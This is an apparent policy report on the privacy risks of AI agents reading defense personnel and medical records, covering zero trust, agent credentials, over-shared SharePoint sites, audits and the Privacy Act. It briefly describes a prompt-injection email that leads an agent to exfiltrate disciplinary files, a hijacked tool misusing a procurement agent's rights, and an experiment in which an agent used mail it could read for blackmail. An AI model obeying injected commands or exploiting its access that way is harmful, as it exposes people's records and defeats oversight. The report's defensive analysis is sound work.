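People leave most of their excess access unused. More than 5,300 Secret Service employees never opened the Chaffetz record, presumably because they weren't curious, were busy, obeyed the rule or didn't know the record existed. None of these reasons would necessarily restrain an agent. If someone on the director's staff had asked an agent to prepare background on the committee's chairman before the hearing, a search for Chaffetz's name would have matched the old job application. The agent might well have opened it and put it in the briefing, even though nobody had set out to snoop. Low rates of human misuse are therefore weak evidence that a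 broad permission will be safe once agents inherit it.

Cases where people misused access they had been granted are a less direct guide to how agents will behave. An agent has no grudge against a manager, no friends on Discord to impress and no personal curiosity about a celebrity's medical chart, so replacing some human readers with agents could reduce the kind of snooping the health auditors found. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the agent did misuse mail it was entitled to read, but only under contrived pressure. For now, misuse by the person instructing the agent seems more likely. Someone using a shared agent with broad rights of its own may only have to ask it a question, whereas Snowden had to write scripts and persuade colleagues to share their credentials.

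Telling an agent to stay within its task is worthwhile, but it is the same kind of control that Teixeira's supervisors used when they twice ordered him to stop and left his access unchanged.

### Whether better logs would help

One advantage of agents is that software can record what they read much more fully than what people read. An ordinary access log shows that a person opened a file, but not what the person understood, remembered or wrote down. Because an agent reads only through its tools, a log can record the user's request, each search, each passage returned and whatever the agent did next. Having the request behind each lookup might have let the services settle many of the 22 medical cases they left open.

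Even the existing logs can expose a false excuse. One user in the health audit claimed to have opened the wrong chart while looking for another patient with the same last name. The log showed no search for such a patient that day, and it showed that the user had also opened the records of other well-known people.

A complete log has drawbacks, though. If it stores the passages an agent read, it becomes another copy of the compromising records and needs its own access limits. It could also be very long. Snowden's downloads escaped notice because heavy traffic was normal for an administrator. Heavy reading is normal for an agent, so an alarm based on volume would miss improper access here too. Reviewers would have to compare what the agent opened with what the user asked for.

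Requiring a stated reason would also work less well for AI agents. The health agency reviews its logs for users who type random characters or flimsy justifications, which works because careless users don't write convincing reasons. A language model can write a plausible reason every time, so the reason would have to come from the user before the record opens.

Deterrence also depends on people. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes two defense officials who argued, after the Manning leaks, that just knowing SIPRNet was monitored would deter "willful mischief". An agent has no career to lose, so monitoring has to deter its user, and someone has to read the log in time to stop misuse. The Secret Service database recorded every lookup of Chaffetz's file, and eighteen senior supervisors knew or should have known what was happening, but the lookups still went on for nine days. One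 office head ordered her staff to stop, and nobody in that office opened the record again, but 25 people elsewhere did.

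## Zero trust and the agent's identity

Any Secret Service employee with an account on the agency's database could open every record in it. Zero trust is a security design intended to prevent such blanket access. Software checks each request, and being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. The Department of Defense has committed to this design for its unclassified and secret systems.

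The executive order on classified information sets conditions for a "person", so it is unclear how they apply to an AI agent. By contrast, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard zero trust guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that can request access. An agent's request therefore goes through the same kind of check as a person's, and the outcome depends largely on whose identity the agent presents.

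### One request, step by step

Suppose a personnel specialist uses a government laptop to open a sergeant's performance report. In NIST's model, the request goes through these steps:

1. A gateway in front of the file store, called the policy enforcement point, receives the request. The store accepts connections only through this gateway.
2. The policy engine, which makes the decision, confirms who the specialist is and checks the state of the laptop, such as whether its software is up to date.
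3. The engine compares the specialist's role and other attributes with the requirements for opening the report. It can also consider the specialist's past behavior and news of current attacks.
4. The engine approves or denies the request and logs the decision.
5. If the engine approves, a component called the policy administrator creates a credential for that session and tells the gateway to open the connection. The connection closes when the work is finished, when time runs out or when a security alert arrives.

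Approval for one resource doesn't carry over to another, so the specialist needs a new decision to open something else. But a resource can be a single file or an entire database. Some older systems can't have a gateway for each file, so one gateway protects the whole collection, and a single approval may cover thousands of records. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind a gateway to an airport's boarding area, where people who have passed through security can walk around freely. An agent there can read far more records in an hour than a person could.

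The engine can judge each request alone or compare it with earlier ones. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. A system that tracks this can send an alert if the number suddenly passes 100.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control grants rights according to a user's job. For example, anyone with the role of commander might be able to read the disciplinary files on a legal office's site. Attribute-based access control checks several facts about the user, the record, the device and the time of the request.

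Take the major's disciplinary file, which the colonel's agent found while ranking candidates for deputy. An attribute-based policy might allow someone to read that file only if all of these are true:

- The user is a commander or a legal officer.
- The user is currently assigned to the case.
- The request comes from a device or server that the Department manages and keeps up to date.

| Request | Role-based policy | Attribute-based policy |
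|---|---|---|
| The colonel opens the file while assigned to the case | Allow | Allow |
| The colonel opens it from a personal phone | Allow | Refuse |
| The colonel's agent opens it after the colonel has left the case | Allow | Refuse |
| The colonel's agent opens it while the colonel is still assigned, in order to rank candidates for deputy | Allow | Allow |

The attribute-based policy would have kept the allegation out of the agent's ranking if the colonel's part in the case had ended and someone had updated the assignment. It fails in the last row, where the colonel meets every condition but has the wrong reason for reading the file.

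The Department's shared identity system isn't ready for policies like this. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November request by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Department's IT, for a prototype replacement. One fault DISA lists is that the current system's old authorization models can't evaluate a user's attributes dynamically. The agency has until September 2027 to provide a system for the whole Department, up to the secret level. In the meantime, individual applications can enforce their own attribute rules, but there are thousands of them, and a DISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* says they have not uniformly adopted the approved identity tools.

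### The Department's targets

The first stage of the Department's zero-trust program is also due in September 2027. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* gives the date as September 30. The 2022 strategy lists 152 activities, and 91 of them make up this first stage, called the "target level", according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The other 61 make up the "advanced level", due by fiscal year 2032.

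Slides by Resnick (2025), from the Department's zero-trust office, apply both deadlines to unclassified and secret IT systems. They also give notional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology, which controls physical equipment.

The activities include dividing networks into small segments and moving applications onto shared identity services. By 2025, 20 of the Department's 24 major IT programs had begun adopting zero trust, according to an official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But finishing an activity doesn't correct the permissions on individual files. If the legal office's site lists the wrong people as readers, a fully compliant system will still let them in after checking them.

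### Three identities an agent can have

An agent can use the rights of the person it works for (permission inheritance), have a service account of its own, or receive a credential limited to one task. For the colonel's search, the choice makes a large difference:

| Identity | What the agent could open | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The colonel's own rights | Everything the colonel can open, including sites from old duties | The colonel's name, and the agent's if the system records both |
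| A service account | Everything the account can open, whoever is asking | The agent's name, and the colonel's only if the agent's software passes it on |
| A credential for one task | The records listed for that task, until the credential expires | The agent, the colonel and the task, if the credential names all three |

Most connectors between outside AI tools and Microsoft's cloud inherit the signed-in user's permissions. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* explains that the tool receives an access token representing both the user and the application. If the log records both, an investigator can distinguish the agent's reading from the user's. If it records only the user, such as a colonel, the investigator can't tell whether the colonel went looking for a major's file or the agent came across it.

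A service account suits an agent that serves a whole office or works overnight when no user is signed in. Its rights have to cover whatever any of its users might need, so they tend to be broad, which makes the account's credentials attractive to steal. Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, gives an example of the danger of such standing access in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organizations. Kovalsky argues that agents' access tends to grow because each new connection solves an immediate problem and nobody reviews the total.

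The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organizations to limit each agent to the exact resources, operations and time that its job needs, and to use credentials that expire when the job is done. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries made this recommendation, including two from the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA. Under this approach, the colonel's agent might get two hours' access to the performance reports of eight candidates, but it couldn't open the legal office's site, even though the colonel could.

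They also recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys, and denying access to any agent missing from a central register. This would be a large job on GenAI.mil, which has hundreds of thousands of agents.

### The confused deputy

Software with broad rights can use them for someone whose own rights are narrow, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. Suppose a clerk who can't open disciplinary files asks the office's shared agent why a sergeant missed a training course. The agent's service account can open those files, so the policy engine approves the read, and the agent's answer mentions a pending charge. The clerk hasn't stolen a password or bypassed a check, and the read looks routine in the log because the agent reads personnel files every day.

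The six agencies give a similar example in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the log entries look legitimate and the organization is slow to notice.

Permission inheritance solves the clerk's case, since the agent would have only the clerk's rights, but it doesn't help when the instructions come from somebody else. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email, a technique called prompt injection. If the colonel's agent reads an email with a hidden command to collect disciplinary files and send them to an outside address, it may obey, using the colonel's full rights. Rose and colleagues gave an early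 version of this warning in 2020, about attackers who might trick the software agents that manage network security.

Ordinary software outside the model can limit the damage. Before it releases a record, it can check that both the agent and the person behind the request have the right to open it, which stops the clerk. A task credential limits the damage from the hidden email, because the agent can reach only the records for the current job. In both cases the software has to repeat the check for each request. The six agencies warn that if a system checks rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

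### Search that filters by permission

Agents find most documents by searching, so much of the protection depends on the search tool. In a permission-filtered search, the index typically stores each passage with a list of who may read its source document. When the colonel's agent searches, the tool finds matching passages, checks the colonel's identity against their lists, and gives the model only the passages the colonel is allowed to read. This is much safer than giving the model everything and telling it to keep some of it secret, because a model can't reveal a passage it never received.

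The filter can work from outdated permissions. Microsoft distinguishes connectors that query the original store each time from those that copy files into a separate index. Suppose the legal office removes the colonel from its site on Monday, but the index doesn't update until Thursday. Until then, the agent could still find the major's file in the index.

In tests dated May 18, 2026, Microsoft asked its own Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarize specific files on SharePoint. None of them opened a file that the user had no right to read. However, ChatGPT and Gemini connectors that copy files apply the permissions that were in place at the last update.

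The tools differed more in how they treated sensitivity labels, which are tags that specify how software should handle a document. Microsoft used a labeled file containing sensitive data and set a policy that barred Copilot from processing it. Copilot followed the policy, but the other three tools could read the file. This is weaker evidence against the other tools than it may seem, since the policy was aimed at Copilot and Microsoft was comparing its own product with competitors'. Still, an administrator can't assume that such a policy will stop another company's agent.

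A tool can also reveal something about a file without opening it. When Microsoft restricted a site to certain groups, Claude told a user outside those groups that it had found a file on the site and briefly summarized it from search metadata. A file name such as "Reprimand" followed by an officer's surname would be compromising by itself.

One setting in the tests, Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery, might have helped the major. It leaves a site's permissions alone but hides its files from searches by users who haven't interacted with them recently. None of the four tools could find a file hidden this way by searching. The colonel could still have opened the disciplinary file deliberately, but the agent probably wouldn't have come across it.

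These were commercial products, and Microsoft tested only SharePoint files, not email. The versions in the Department's cloud may behave differently.

### What depends on correct labels

Permissions determine who can open a document, and a label can determine what software may do with it. If a supervisor saves a reprimand as "notes" and leaves it unlabeled, only the permissions protect it. In Microsoft's tests, all four tools could read an unlabeled file containing sensitive data.

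Scanning software can label some files automatically by looking for patterns such as Social Security numbers. This works well for pay records, but it can miss a paragraph about an affair, which has no such pattern. Attribute-based policies depend on labels, so a rule about disciplinary files can't protect one that nobody has labeled.

It is hard to say how many personnel records have wrong or missing labels. In an August 2026 notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force said that outdated programs contributed to high error rates and frequent overclassification in its classified documents. Overclassification keeps a document from people who could safely read it, while a missing label on a reprimand opens it to people who shouldn't. The notice therefore suggests that manual marking is unreliable, but it doesn't show how often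 marking errors expose anyone's record.

### When a permitted read is still wrong

Zero trust does not determine whether opening a record is appropriate to the task. Rose and colleagues say a user should get only the "least privileges needed to complete the task", but their policy engine has no separate input for the task. It considers the request, the user, the device, the resource's requirements and current threats, so it can't distinguish an agent opening a record for a disciplinary case from one opening it to help choose a deputy.

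Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human resources employee's valid credentials and computer may still be able to open an employee database. Their main answer is to look for unusual behavior, which works poorly for agents because agents normally read so much. It might also miss a case like the major's, where the harm came from a single file.

Kovalsky adds that repeated checks in zero-trust systems are designed around signals about human users, such as their location and the condition of their device. An agent may authenticate once and then run a long series of searches from the same server without triggering another check.

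### Guidance on agents, and access limited by purpose

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a paper made up mostly of questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimum rights for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions, and how to handle authority that a user delegates to it. The project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so it doesn't cover tools that only retrieve passages and answer questions from them.

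The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on October 27 NIST published ten design principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Decisions about what the agent may do should be separate from its own decisions about what to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and a practical guide is still to come.

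The six cybersecurity agencies go further, recommending agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and advising against ever giving them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would keep agents from reading disciplinary files and medical notes at all. But it is only advice, and the Department's leaders have been pushing for wider access. According to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a January 2026 memo created the War Data Platform partly to standardize data access for "agentic AI".

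In August, the Department's chief information officer issued narrower rules on AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the rules require approved AI coding services to let designated authorities monitor and audit their use. They also bar developers from entering non-public information into unapproved AI tools. They do not govern which personnel records an agent may read.

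To limit access by purpose, the Department would have to include the reason for a request in its access policy. The colonel might choose "select a deputy" from a menu, and the software would issue a credential for the kinds of records the personnel office had approved for that purpose. Booth and colleagues are considering an attribute-based standard called Next Generation Access Control, which supports detailed rules, delegation and updates triggered by events. Such an update could, for instance, end the credential when the colonel fills the post.

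The software would also need to test the stated reason, or the colonel could pick whichever purpose gave access to the most files. It could check whether the deputy's post was vacant, much as the older military health systems check for an appointment. This works for tasks that leave a record in another system. A request such as "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting" is much harder to check. It could justify reading almost anything, and it is the kind of job people want to give an agent.

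## Misconfigured permissions, breaches and audit findings

An access check is only as accurate as the permissions it is based on. If an office mistakenly shares a folder of medical notes with the whole network, even a zero-trust system will open it for any user on that network and their AI agents. Nobody knows how common such over-sharing is on defense networks, since an office that noticed a wrong permission would normally correct it. The evidence comes from a few incidents, some audits and a yearly count of privacy breaches.

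### The Air Force's SharePoint sites

Around the start of October 2025, the IT directorate of the Air Force Personnel Center emailed airmen about a "critical" exposure of personal and health information. The email linked the exposure to permissions on SharePoint, the Microsoft service where Air Force offices store and share files. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites*, a spokesperson confirmed that the email was genuine and the Air Force was investigating "a privacy-related issue".

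The Air Force confirmed little else and did not say how many people's records were open, for how long, or whether anyone had read them. Its spokesperson could not explain what part permissions had played. Cyber Daily's *US Air Force warns of SharePoint data breach* (2025) went further and reported that the service had confirmed an impact on personal and health data. The email describes such an exposure, but it was an early warning from an IT office, and the investigation had only begun.

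It is also unclear how much the Air Force shut down. The email announced a block on every SharePoint site, and Security Report's *US Air Force Probes Potential SharePoint-Linked Privacy Breach* adds that the notice allowed up to two weeks to restore access. But Air & Space Forces Magazine understood that the service kept using SharePoint while it worked on the problem.

Some coverage, such as TechRadar's *US Air Force investigating data breach caused by Microsoft SharePoint issue*, conflated this incident with a hacking campaign from that July, in which attackers later linked to China exploited a flaw in SharePoint servers that organizations run on their own premises. Microsoft said the flaw did not affect its cloud version, which the Air Force had moved to in 2022. A software patch can fix such a flaw, but it won't correct a folder that an office has shared with too many colleagues.

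The Air Force does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. The June 2026 privacy memorandum, which promises new tools for site owners, doesn't mention the 2025 exposure. The memorandum also tightened breach reporting (Department of the Air Force, 2026). Anyone who discovers a possible breach must tell the local privacy manager without delay, and a service member who fails to do so violates military law. The manager then has 24 hours to notify a senior official in the chain of command.

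Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs a cybersecurity division at Carnegie Mellon University, would not discuss the investigation but told the magazine that many data owners don't properly document who has access to a site or why. Without that record, a later administrator can't easily tell a mistaken permission from a deliberate one.

### How an agent changes the odds

The Air Force had more than 6,000 SharePoint sites and libraries in 2022. It has not said how many had the wrong permissions, so the following calculation assumes 6,000 sites, 6 of which hold compromising records that everyone in the service can open because the permissions are wrong.

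If an airman visits 20 of the 6,000 sites at random, each of the six has a 1 in 300 chance of being among them. The chance of missing all six is about (299/300)⁶, or 98 percent, so the airman has a 2 percent chance of visiting at least one. An agent whose search covers every site the airman may open can reach all six from the first query.

| Sites covered | Chance that they include a wrongly open one |
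|---|---|
| 20, visited by a person | 2% |
| 50, searched by an agent confined to them | 5% |
| 1,000, searched by an agent confined to them | 67% |
| Every site the user may open | 100%, with all six in reach |

An agent won't necessarily read every site it can reach, since a question about parking permits is unlikely to bring up a medical note. A second assumption is that one search in 1,000 returns a passage from the six sites. A user whose agent runs 20 searches every working day, or about 5,000 a year, would then receive such a passage about five times a year. A human resources office would probably receive more, because its queries contain people's names.

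People mostly visit the sites of their own office and neighboring ones, so their chance of finding a wrongly open site depends on where the mistakes are. In a large workforce, someone will find one even without an agent. If one site in 1,000 is wrongly open and 1,000 airmen each visit 20 sites at random, about 20 of them should find one. Air & Space Forces Magazine found airmen on an unofficial Reddit page describing problems with SharePoint permissions, at least one of which involved personal information.

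Ordinary SharePoint search also covers every file its user has permission to open, but a person has to think of search terms, scan the results and decide which files to open. An agent can try ten versions of a query and read all the results within a minute, and the user may never see which files it opened.

Limiting which sites an agent can search works better than correcting permissions one site at a time, as the 50-site row shows. If the Air Force fixed three of the six wrongly open sites, a fully connected agent could still reach the other three. Site owners could also be required to certify their permissions before an agent's search tool includes their sites. If 500 sites were certified and had the same error rate as the rest, the tool would cover an average of 0.5 wrongly open sites instead of six, but the agent would miss useful documents on the other 5,500.

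### An Army prototype that let every user see everything

The Air Force's permissions were apparently wrong in places. An early version of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) had hardly any limits separating one user's access from another's. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared live data. Like the War Data Platform, it combines data that used to sit in separate systems, though it isn't a personnel system.

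On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote an internal memo calling for the Army to treat it as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report, any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed, one of which had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities.

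On a system like that, permission inheritance gives no protection, because even an agent with the most junior user's rights can open everything. Without logs, the Army would also have had no direct way to find out what the agent had read. The memo warns that users could misuse sensitive data but gives no instance of anyone doing so.

Anduril, which led the team building the prototype, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Its partner Palantir said that no vulnerabilities were found in its platform. That may be true, but the memo covered the whole system. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that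 the Army told Breaking Defense it had mitigated several of the risks. None of these replies explains how the system now decides who may see what.

Some leniency is reasonable here, since the memo described an early prototype and security reviews are meant to find such faults. But Chiulli also objected to the pace of the work, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. The pace has not slowed. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. In June the Army chose the company to lead the data layer that NGC2 units will share, which will also connect AI models.

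The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes this as a move from prototyping to delivery, starting with two infantry divisions. One of them had practiced fighting through simulated cyberattacks in May. The announcement doesn't mention limits on what authorized users can open, and the lack of such limits was one of the main criticisms in the memo.

### The theft of 21.5 million background investigations

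In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had stolen the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a clearance or a government job, and the other 1.8 million or so were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. The files included completed clearance questionnaires. A related theft took the personnel records of about 4.2 million people, many of them among the 21.5 million, bringing the total affected to more than 22 million.

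The intruders got in with a contractor's stolen login. A House committee that investigated the breach in 2016 found that they entered in May 2014, while OPM was watching a different intruder on its network. OPM expelled the first intruder later that month but missed the second group, which took the investigation files over the summer. OPM did not yet require most users to log in with a smartcard as well as a password, and the committee concluded that requiring both earlier could have delayed or limited the theft.

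Afterward the government pushed agencies to adopt smartcard logins. These work well for people, but an agent with a service account has to use a stored key or token, which attackers can steal, as they did in the Drift case. An intruder inside an account with a connected agent also would not need to learn where the sensitive files are, because the agent could look for them.

The President also moved responsibility for the vetting systems from OPM to the Department of Defense, which began building National Background Investigation Services in 2016 to replace them. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that the Department planned to finish in 2019, missed that date and several later ones, and paused the program in 2024 to rethink it. By then it had spent $2.4 billion, more than half of it on keeping the old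 systems running. The Department now expects to finish modernizing in fiscal year 2027 and to shut down the old equipment a year later.

The Department has owned OPM's old vetting systems since October 2020, but in February 2026 they were still running on OPM's network. Their replacement is unfinished more than ten years after the OPM breach. The Department is moving the data to the cloud, where outside tools are usually easier to connect. That would make it easier to build an agent for investigators, but also to connect an unauthorized one.

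### Audits of the vetting systems

GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) examined six of these systems, three new and three inherited from OPM. All six had the highest impact rating, meaning that a breach could do severe harm. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs them, had fully completed only 11 of the 16 preparatory tasks that the Department's risk rules require. For example, it had not assessed the risks to each system. It had also chosen its protections from a 2013 edition of federal guidance that lacked a newer category of controls on personal data.

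Two of the findings bear directly on who can read a vetting file:

- The access plan for the new system called for a review every quarter, but the auditors saw no evidence that anyone had reviewed it.
- The agency recorded certain events in its logs and had investigated at least some of the suspicious ones. But it couldn't explain why those events would be enough to reconstruct an incident afterward.

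The second gap would widen if someone connected an agent, because a log of opened files wouldn't show what the user had asked for.

The audit mostly tested planning and paperwork, so it doesn't show that anyone improperly read a vetting file. GAO was examining the technical protections separately, for a report it planned to restrict because the contents were sensitive. The public therefore can't tell how well these systems prevent unauthorized access.

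The Department agreed with 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* reported in September 2025 that the Department had acted on all 13 and that auditors were still checking whether the fixes worked. As of October 2025, GAO had closed the three recommendations on privacy requirements, an agency-wide risk assessment and oversight of the privacy controls. It had not closed those on reviewing policies and choosing what to log.

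Results for CUI more broadly were somewhat better. In 2022 GAO reported that the Department was 80 to 89 percent compliant with 266 required security controls for systems holding CUI.

### Progress toward the zero-trust deadline

The Department's components had completed 14 percent of their target-level zero-trust activities by February 2025, according to the U.S. Army, with 31 months left before the deadline. To finish on time, the Department would have to work about five times as fast as it had since the strategy was issued in late 2022. Progress may be uneven, though, because many activities take years of preparation and could all finish near the deadline.

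The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) assessed the plans of 11 components and found seven complete. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which keeps the pay records, had one of the incomplete plans. In June 2025, GAO (2025) reported that four of 24 major IT business programs had no plan for meeting the deadline.

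By contrast, the agency that holds the vetting files says it started early. Its chief information officer, Jeanette Duncan, said in March 2026 that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did", according to MeriTalk. Duncan was describing the agency's own work, and it is unclear from the remark and the 2025 figures how much of the Department will be ready in September 2027.

Attribute-based policies depend on identity management and data tagging, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports that both were behind. Tagging is probably the slower job, because it means going through years of documents whose authors may have left.

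Most of the latest audit results are not public. In July 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) made recommendations on the Department's information security in fiscal year 2025, but the public notice doesn't include the findings.

### Counting privacy breaches

GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity*, published in November 2022, gives the number of breaches of personal information that the Department reported each year:

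| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 928 | 791 | 930 | 1,187 | 1,551 | 1,608 | 1,891 |

The total doubled in six years, though some of the increase may come from better reporting. The series also ends well before the Department gave agents to its workforce, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show the agents' effect.

Breaches in this count range from very small to large, so the yearly totals can't show how many people were affected. The federal definition includes an email sent to the wrong person, a lost laptop, and an authorized user who looks at personal information for an unauthorized purpose. In February 2024 DefenseScoop reported that the Department was notifying more than 26,000 people about a single incident, in which a service provider had accidentally exposed emails online a year earlier.

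People don't always hear about a breach of their own records. From a random sample of 152 breach reports from 2017 to 2020, GAO estimated that the Department had decided to notify people in about 20 percent of cases and not to in 66 percent, for instance because harm seemed unlikely. The rest were pending. Where the Department had decided to notify people, only about 18 percent of the forms recorded that it had done so within ten days. Auditors also reviewed 30 forms and couldn't fully confirm for any of them that someone had properly assessed the risk of harm. The Department was then building a new reporting system that would require an assessment each time.

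The definition also covers cases where an unauthorized person "potentially accesses" personal information. An over-shared site can therefore be a breach before anyone opens it, but it is counted only after someone notices and reports it. Agents could help find more of these sites. For example, a privacy office could give an agent an account with only the most basic rights, have it search for words such as "reprimand" and "diagnosis", and then correct the permissions on whatever the agent found.

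An agent might make breaches harder to notice in everyday use. A person who comes across a colleague's medical file can report it. If an agent reads the same file while ranking candidates for a post, its user may see only the ranking and not know there is a breach to report.

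## The Privacy Act: which records it covers

The Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on how agencies handle personal records, restricts disclosure only of records that an agency keeps in a particular way. Whether it protects a file from an AI agent depends more on how staff normally find the file than on how damaging the contents are. An office that shares a folder of medical notes too widely therefore breaks the Department's rules on personal information but may not violate the Act.

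### Record, individual and system of records

Under the Act, a record is any piece or set of information "about an individual" that an agency maintains and that includes the person's name or another identifier, such as a number, fingerprint or photograph. The Act lists medical history, financial transactions and employment history among its examples. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2020), courts disagree over how closely a document must concern someone to be "about" them. A reprimand or a diagnosis would qualify under any of their interpretations. A supervisor's private notes generally don't count, but one appeals court held that they can become records once someone uses them to decide an employee's future.

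The Privacy Act defines an individual as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. It therefore does little for foreign nationals who work on US bases abroad, although a later statute gives citizens of certain countries some of the Act's remedies.

A system of records is a group of records that an agency controls and "from which information is retrieved by the name of the individual", or by a number or other identifier assigned to that person. The Privacy Act's disclosure rule protects only records "contained in a system of records". An agency may not disclose such a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person concerned, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception lets employees see records they need for their duties.

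Congress apparently chose a narrow definition to spare agencies work. Because the Act gives people a right to see and correct their own records, a broader definition might require an agency to search all its files for any mention of a person's name.

### Why a search box is not enough

The leading case involved Wanda Henke, who co-owned an earthquake-engineering company that applied three times for money from a Commerce Department technology program. After the program turned the company down, she asked for the reviewers' written comments. Staff filed the proposals by number, but they also had databases with about 70 fields, including the name of each applicant's contact person. An employee could type in "Wanda Henke", get the proposal number and fetch the paper file.

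The trial court held that the ability to retrieve the files by name was enough to make them a system of records. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. Wald (1996), in *Wanda Henke, Appellee, v. United States Department of Commerce*, pointed out that the statute uses the phrase "is retrieved", whereas rival bills in 1974 covered records that "may be retrieved" by name or were "computer-accessible". The agency said it didn't look people up by name in practice. Henke's only examples were two searches that staff had made at her request.

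Wald wrote that there is "no magic number" of occasional name searches that turns a group of records into a system. A court should consider what the agency does, why it gathered the information, and how its staff actually retrieve it. For an agency such as the FBI, which compiles information on people to investigate them, even a few searches by name may be enough. An agency can't escape the Act by declining to declare a system if its staff do retrieve records by name.

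### An agent looks up an officer in a personnel database

When an agent looks up a named officer in a declared personnel database, the disclosure rule covers the record. In 2024 the Department of Defense published a notice for one such system, Military Human Resource Records, which includes pay, assignments, performance information and promotion decisions. The rule should still apply when software enters the name, because the software is doing the agency's work. The rule applies to every record in the system, so it should also cover a query for everyone whose wages a court has garnished, which contains no name.

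Information usually keeps its Privacy Act protection when someone copies it elsewhere. The Department of Justice cites several appeals court rulings supporting this, including one about a summary officials compiled from records retrieved by name. Personnel data that the War Data Platform takes from a declared system should therefore remain protected on the platform.

It is less clear whether the platform's copy needs its own notice. In 1997 another appeals court found that a tax agency's database of extracts from two declared systems was not a new system, because only the same users could open it for the same purposes. The War Data Platform exists partly to give data to new users for new purposes, so the court's reasoning suggests that its copy needs a separate notice.

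### An agent finds a memo on a shared drive

If an agent instead searches a shared drive by topic and returns a memo about the officer, the rule probably doesn't cover that memo. A federal trial court reached this result in *York v. Harvey* (Howell, 2012), a very similar case in which a person did the search.

An Army Reserve colonel wrote a memo about an employee's mental health and saved it on her own work computer. Before deploying to Iraq, she followed an order to move her files to a shared drive so that her superiors could use them. While looking for documents for an assignment in March 2007, the employee, Lawanda York, searched the drive for "standards" and found files about herself. She asked a colleague to search for her name, and the colleague could open the files too.

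Howell ruled for the Army. The drive had more than 13,000 folders and wasn't set up for finding people by name. York's surname was in the file names, so a search for it found the files, but she had no evidence that staff used the drive that way. She also couldn't show that anyone else had read the files before she found them. Howell called the Army's handling of the memo "unfortunate and unacceptable" but found no violation of the Act.

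The result could differ if the memo repeated information from a protected system. In one Navy case, a court applied the Act to a press release about an officer's punishment because the underlying documents came from a system of records. Another appeals court found *Henke*'s narrow test unconvincing for a document that seemed to belong to an existing formal system. A copy of an official disciplinary record is therefore more likely to be protected than a colonel's own memo.

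The same distinction matters for the major whose disciplinary file came up when the colonel's agent was ranking candidates for deputy. The legal office's site is probably a system of records if staff normally find cases by the name of the accused, but it may not be if they find them only by case number. Courts have held that the Act did not cover certain files because staff retrieved them by case number, date or job announcement number.

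### An agent answers questions about people all day

Suppose a headquarters connects an agent to a drive like York's, and staff ask it about colleagues by name fifty times a day. The Department has never declared the drive a system of records. Staff could already search it by name, but now they do so routinely.

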